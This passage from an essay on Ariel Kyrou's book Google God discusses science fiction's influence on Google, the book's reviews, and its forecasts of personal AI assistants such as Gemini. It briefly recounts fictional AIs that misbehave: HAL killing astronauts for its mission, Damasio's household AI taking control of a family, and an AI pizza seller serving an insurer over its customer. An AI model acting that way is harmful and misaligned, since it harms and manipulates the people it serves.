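This objection is a good answer to talk of births and children, but it is less reassuring about HAL. HAL does not choose its own goal either, yet it kills the astronauts because it thinks they endanger the mission that people gave it. A machine with only technical autonomy can therefore be dangerous, so the objection does not invalidate Kyrou's use of the film.

Ganascia also argues that science and science fiction have swapped places. Writers and film-makers used to draw on scientific results, whereas scientists and engineers now draw on science fiction to justify their research. This may support Kyrou less than it seems to. Ganascia grants that fiction matters in laboratories, but people often justify a decision after making it, so an engineer who cites *2001* in a funding request may have wanted to build the machine anyway.

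Kyrou replies that Ganascia is too quick to assume that influence should run only from science to fiction. In his view, imaginaries exist both before and after scientific work. Kubrick, for example, developed HAL with advice from Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher and science fiction enthusiast, and more than thirty years later Brin used HAL to describe a search engine. Google has also inspired fiction, including the historian George Dyson's short story "Engineers' Dreams", about Google becoming the first true AI, as Gizmodo's *George Dyson's New Scifi Story About How Google Achieves Consciousness* reports.

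Kyrou is right about the history, but his reply makes his thesis harder to prove. If AI researchers helped to create HAL, an engineer who admires HAL is partly admiring earlier AI research, and it is hard to say what the fiction added. Kyrou wants fiction and science to influence each other, and thinks the real mistake is to confuse them.

### Science fiction as a remedy

Kyrou compares science fiction to the Greek *pharmakon*, which can be both a poison and a remedy. Science fiction harms people who take its fantasies for forecasts, but it can help others by showing them several possible futures, so that they stop treating the one a company promotes as inevitable. He wants counter-fictions to help people in this way.

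In Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), most of humanity has vanished, and the survivors disagree about why. One thinks that people reached a higher state, while another thinks that they ruined the Earth and caused civilization to collapse. Other explanations include aliens and superintelligent machines. Seven years later, in his NASA lecture, Vinge presented one of these explanations as a scientific prediction. Kyrou finds the novel more careful than the lecture because a novelist can leave the question open.

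Kyrou's most useful example for thinking about Google is the swibble, from Dick's short story "Service Call" (1955). A repairman comes to a man's door to mend a swibble, a device the man has never heard of. The swibble is an artificial telepathic creature from the future that keeps citizens loyal to the ruling ideology. The repairman sees it only as a machine that needs servicing, and Kyrou says Dick reduces the obedience of a whole population to a plumbing problem.

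The story is funny because the characters discuss the repair without ever discussing whether people ought to obey. A change to a search engine's ranking can raise the same problem on a much smaller scale, since engineers may call it maintenance even though it also affects whose pages people read. The Swibble is much nastier than Google because it reads minds and enforces loyalty, but the comparison helps readers notice when a technical description hides a political choice.

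Kyrou gave Frédéric Joignot a more recent example in *2025 : entre dystopie et utopie* (2025), a 2024 story by the French novelist Alain Damasio about a family living with a powerful AI built into their apartment. The AI seems kind and practical at first, but it becomes like a drug and ends up controlling their whole lives. Unlike HAL, it gains its power by being helpful, as Google does in Kyrou's account.

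It is uncertain whether such stories change anyone's behaviour, just as it is uncertain whether *2001* changed Google's. Kyrou cannot consistently assume that fiction influences readers when it warns them but doubt that it does when it tempts them, or the reverse. *Blade Runner* warns of a society whose humans have less humanity than some of its androids, yet Kyrou admits that engineers still enjoyed it as a source of ideas. In 2019 Ganascia published a satirical novel about transhumanism, whose title means "This morning, Mum was uploaded", under the name Gabriel Naej.

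## How the book was read and how its forecasts have fared

The only traceable responses to *Google God* are two reviews from the autumn of 2010, a master's thesis, an afterword to an artist's book and a chapter by a literary scholar. None is hostile, and only Bortzmeyer's short review discusses several of the book's arguments. These responses are too few to show what French readers in general thought of the book.

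### The reviews of autumn 2010

*Libération* published Frédérique Roussel's review, "Les arcanes du dieu Google" ("The mysteries of the god Google"), on 16 October 2010. Ousset had quoted it by the time she defended her thesis on 18 November.

Bortzmeyer reviewed Kyrou's book on the same day. He liked that Kyrou knew his subject and could criticize Google while explaining why it had succeeded. His praise carries some weight because he is an engineer who notices technical mistakes and complains about them. But he does not ask whether Google's founders had read the novelists Kyrou cites.

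He ends by calling Google's users little bees that pollinate the great hive of knowledge every day for free. Bees pollinate flowers, not hives, and the mistake obscures part of Moulier-Boutang's idea, which is that most of the benefit arises outside the hive.

### The comparison with Cassin

Bortzmeyer reviewed Barbara Cassin's *Google-moi* when it came out (Bortzmeyer, 2007) and later added a line telling people to read Kyrou's *Google God* instead.

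Cassin specializes in ancient Greek rhetoric. The French subtitle of her book means "America's second mission". She argues that Google combines a plan to organize all knowledge with a promise to be good, and that American politicians justify their country's mission to the world in much the same way. She also attacks the idea that Google is a democracy of clicks, because counting clicks and links measures opinion, but citizens in a democracy also argue with one another and decide things together. She thinks something is lost when research comes to mean retrieving data, and when Google treats other languages as local variants of a simplified global English.

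The way PageRank works supports her point about democracy. It treats links as votes but gives some far more weight than others, which may be a sensible way to find good pages but would be unacceptable in an election.

Bortzmeyer thought that Cassin used any argument she could find against Google. She criticized its terms of use for guaranteeing nothing, though he pointed out that practically all such documents do the same. She also attacked Wikipedia, an open organization with a free licence, which he considered the opposite of Google. He found her tone pedantic and listed errors, such as confusing open standards with open source and spelling Alan Turing's name with an umlaut. She spent many pages on Quaero, a European search engine project that he said had disappeared before her book came out.

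Some of these complaints are fair, especially the one about the terms of use, but the mistaken umlaut on Turing's name does not affect Cassin's argument about democracy. Bortzmeyer also asked whether a monopoly by a French-speaking company would have been better. It would not, but this does not answer Cassin's worry about languages, because a French monopoly could also treat English or Breton as a local flavour. He did like the end of her book, where she argues for looser intellectual property rules.

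Kyrou is probably the better guide to the culture of Google's engineers, but Cassin asks a better question about what a search engine does to knowledge. Her argument also depends less on guesswork, because Google published the slogans she interprets and readers can judge her interpretation. Kyrou has to show that novels and films influenced people who seldom said so.

### Later readers

Ousset took Kyrou's question about neutral technology from *Libération* and misspelled his name as "Kyriou". Her introduction does not engage with his argument, but her own change of mind is relevant to it. She had noticed people around her typing their symptoms into Google and then reading forums on the health site Doctissimo, where anxious people reassured or frightened one another. At first she wanted to argue that the internet produces a kind of psychosis. She later decided that she had been repeating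 a familiar story about the internet without noticing her own prejudices, and made its critics' gloomy image of it her subject instead.

Her change of mind raises a difficulty for Kyrou. If engineers have an imaginary, their critics have one too, and a title that combines God with Big Brother draws on many frightening stories. Kyrou could accept this, since he does not think an imaginary is a bad thing, but he would then need to check his own picture of Google as carefully as he checks the company's picture of itself.

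The art critic Margherita Balzerani quotes page 14 of *Google God* in her afterword to Meunier's *My Google Search History* (2011), a printed record of the artist's own queries. Kyrou writes in that passage that "Google is the internet", and that the internet is becoming the brain of the planet and our world. He also calls Google the strongest and most symbolic player in a new age of capitalism, based on spreading information and using knowledge instead of accumulating capital.

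In 2007 Bortzmeyer complained that people typed "Wikipédia" into Google to reach the encyclopedia instead of using its address, a habit that supports the first claim. For them, Google was the way into the web. By 2010, though, people had other ways in. Facebook announced that July that it had more than 500 million active members. Earlier that year, as Ousset recounts, five journalists had shut themselves away to see how much of the news they could learn from Facebook and Twitter alone.

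The claim that Google's capitalism has left the accumulation of capital behind has aged less well. Google still earns money from information, but its AI runs in data centres full of expensive machines, so the company still has to accumulate capital. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software, increased its revenue by 82% in a year, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* (2026).

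Balzerani goes further than these quotations, writing that Google is taking the place of God as the one who supposedly knows everything. In the online version of the work, a synthetic voice reads out the artist's queries like a litany, though the last query in the book is a practical one, asking what Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button is. Kyrou did not coin the word "everyware", which Balzerani links to the American writer Adam Greenfield, who had published a book with that title in 2006.

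Bertrand Gervais, in *Google et la société de la requête*, uses Kyrou's sentence about everyware to describe a society in which people live by making queries, but he does not examine the rest of the book. He is mainly interested in artists who turn Google's tools against it. One of his examples counts against the comparison with God, because it shows that Google can be fooled, which an all-knowing being could not be. Meunier changed the information about Marcel Duchamp's *L.H.O.O.Q.*, a picture of the Mona Lisa with a moustache, in Google's database of facts, the Knowledge Graph. For a while, Google's answers described the 1919 work as "Net Art".

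### The guardian angel

Kyrou's most testable forecast comes from his 2009 article for *Multitudes*. According to its abstract, Google's imaginary leads, within one or two generations, to personal information agents for a post-PC era. Kyrou then describes a bolder version, in which a Google AI would in a sense "live" through robotic persons. These guardian angels would know everything about us and might become, "sans rire" ("no joke"), our "best friends". In the journal's English abstract, the angels know "all of us" rather than everything about us, which is a weaker claim.

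Kyrou was describing the direction of Google's ambitions, without promising that any of this would happen. If a generation lasts about 25 years, his forecast covers 2034 to 2059. It is too early to say that it has failed, though parts of it have already come true.

Others had expected such agents before Kyrou. In 1987 Apple made a film about the Knowledge Navigator, a talking assistant on a screen that managed a professor's calls and research. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said in May 2007 that he wanted people to be able to ask Google what they should do tomorrow and which job they should take. A critic could have made the same forecast from business news without reading any science fiction, so its success does little to confirm Kyrou's method.

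The image of a guardian angel raises a question that Schmidt left out, which is whom the angel works for. In his 2018 essay, Kyrou retells a story by Anne-Caroline Paucot that the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani included in a report on French AI strategy. A woman called Kim wants a Mexican pizza, but the AI selling it knows her medical history and advises against chilli because of her haemorrhoids. If she insists, her insurance will cost 30% more. The AI does look after her health, but on terms that suit the insurer, and it can file a complaint against her if she protests too rudely.

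### Kurzweil, DeepMind and Gemini

In December 2012, Google hired Ray Kurzweil, whose singularity Kyrou had made the symbol of Google's imaginary three years earlier. The hire looks like strong support for Kyrou's reading, though Kurzweil's work at Google was more modest than his prophecies. He led a language team whose products included Smart Reply, which offers Gmail users short ready-made answers to their messages. Kyrou wrote in 2018 that Kurzweil still seemed very far from having invented the AI that Google's founders dreamed of.

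Kurzweil also worked on chatbots. By 2016, Kyrou's guardian angel had become the subject of an ordinary newspaper story. The Star's *Google will let you turn yourself into a bot* described future "imaginary friends" that could order shoes for people or comfort them in hard times, and would know so much about what we do that they would know us better than we know ourselves.

Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 mattered more in the end. Two years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom Kyrou ranks as the world's third-best Go player. Kyrou is more interested in DeepMind's stated aim of building a general AI that could solve many kinds of problems with little prior knowledge. He wrongly places the company inside Google X, the group's laboratory for experimental projects, when it remained a separate unit. In April 2023 Google merged it with another of its AI teams, Google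 Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

Gemini is also the name of Google's assistant. Its app had 950 million monthly users on 22 July 2026 and more than a billion by 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, confirmed the milestone with its quarterly results on 28 October. The app gained 350 million users in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The number of daily users had tripled in a year by July, as Free Press Journal reports, and AI Mode, a version of Google Search that answers in conversation, also had over a billion monthly users.

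These numbers confirm the modest half of the forecast. People got personal information agents on their phones within one generation, not two. The numbers are much weaker evidence of friendship, because someone who asks Gemini for one recipe a month counts as a monthly user.

The assistant's knowledge of its users is growing but incomplete. Since September 2023 Google has let people connect its chatbot, then called Bard, to their Gmail and documents so that it can find a booking or summarize a file. In March 2025 it added an option for Gemini to use a person's search history, with their permission. Meunier's book was a printout of this kind of record, and fourteen years later Google's software could use such a record to guess what the person wanted.

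That may not amount to knowing someone. In his afterword to Meunier, Étienne Gatti argues that a list of queries cannot support a biography, except the one a reader wants to imagine. Two people may search for the same illness, one because he has it and the other because she is writing a novel. An assistant that can also read their email may be able to tell them apart, so Gatti's point is weaker now than in 2011, though it still applies to anything people never type, say or photograph.

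Kyrou's forecast of robotic persons is further from coming true. Google bought eight robotics companies in late 2013 and put Andy Rubin in charge of them, but Kyrou wrote in 2018 that the venture had soon come to nothing. Google DeepMind later resumed work on robots, but the assistant that a billion people use, like the operating system in *Her*, has no body.

Rijo reports that agents will come to Google Search next and that ways of making money from them will follow. If an agent books a hotel instead of suggesting links, the user may never see the other hotels, so a payment from the chosen hotel could do more harm than an advertisement beside a list of results. Brin and Page worried in 1998 that search engines would favour advertisers, and that worry applies even more to an agent acting as the user's guardian angel.

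### Rivals

Kyrou did not foresee that other companies would compete so strongly for the same role. His 2009 abstract describes one AI, which belongs to Google. By 2018 he was discussing Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, but he still treated Google as the exemplary case. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made talking to an AI a habit for millions of people before Google did, even though Google had a monopoly in search and its own researchers had invented the design behind ChatGPT.

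Competition makes it harder for any one company to know everything about a person. Somebody may keep their email with Google, their messages with Apple and their confessional conversations with ChatGPT, so each company knows only part of their life. But competition also gives each company a reason to ask for more, because an assistant that remembers a user's family, work and health is more useful and harder to replace. People may therefore end up with several companies that each know a great deal about them. That would fit the book's subtitle, *Big Brother n'existe pas, il est partout* ("Big Brother doesn't exist, he is everywhere"), fairly well, but not its title, which suggests a single all-knowing company.
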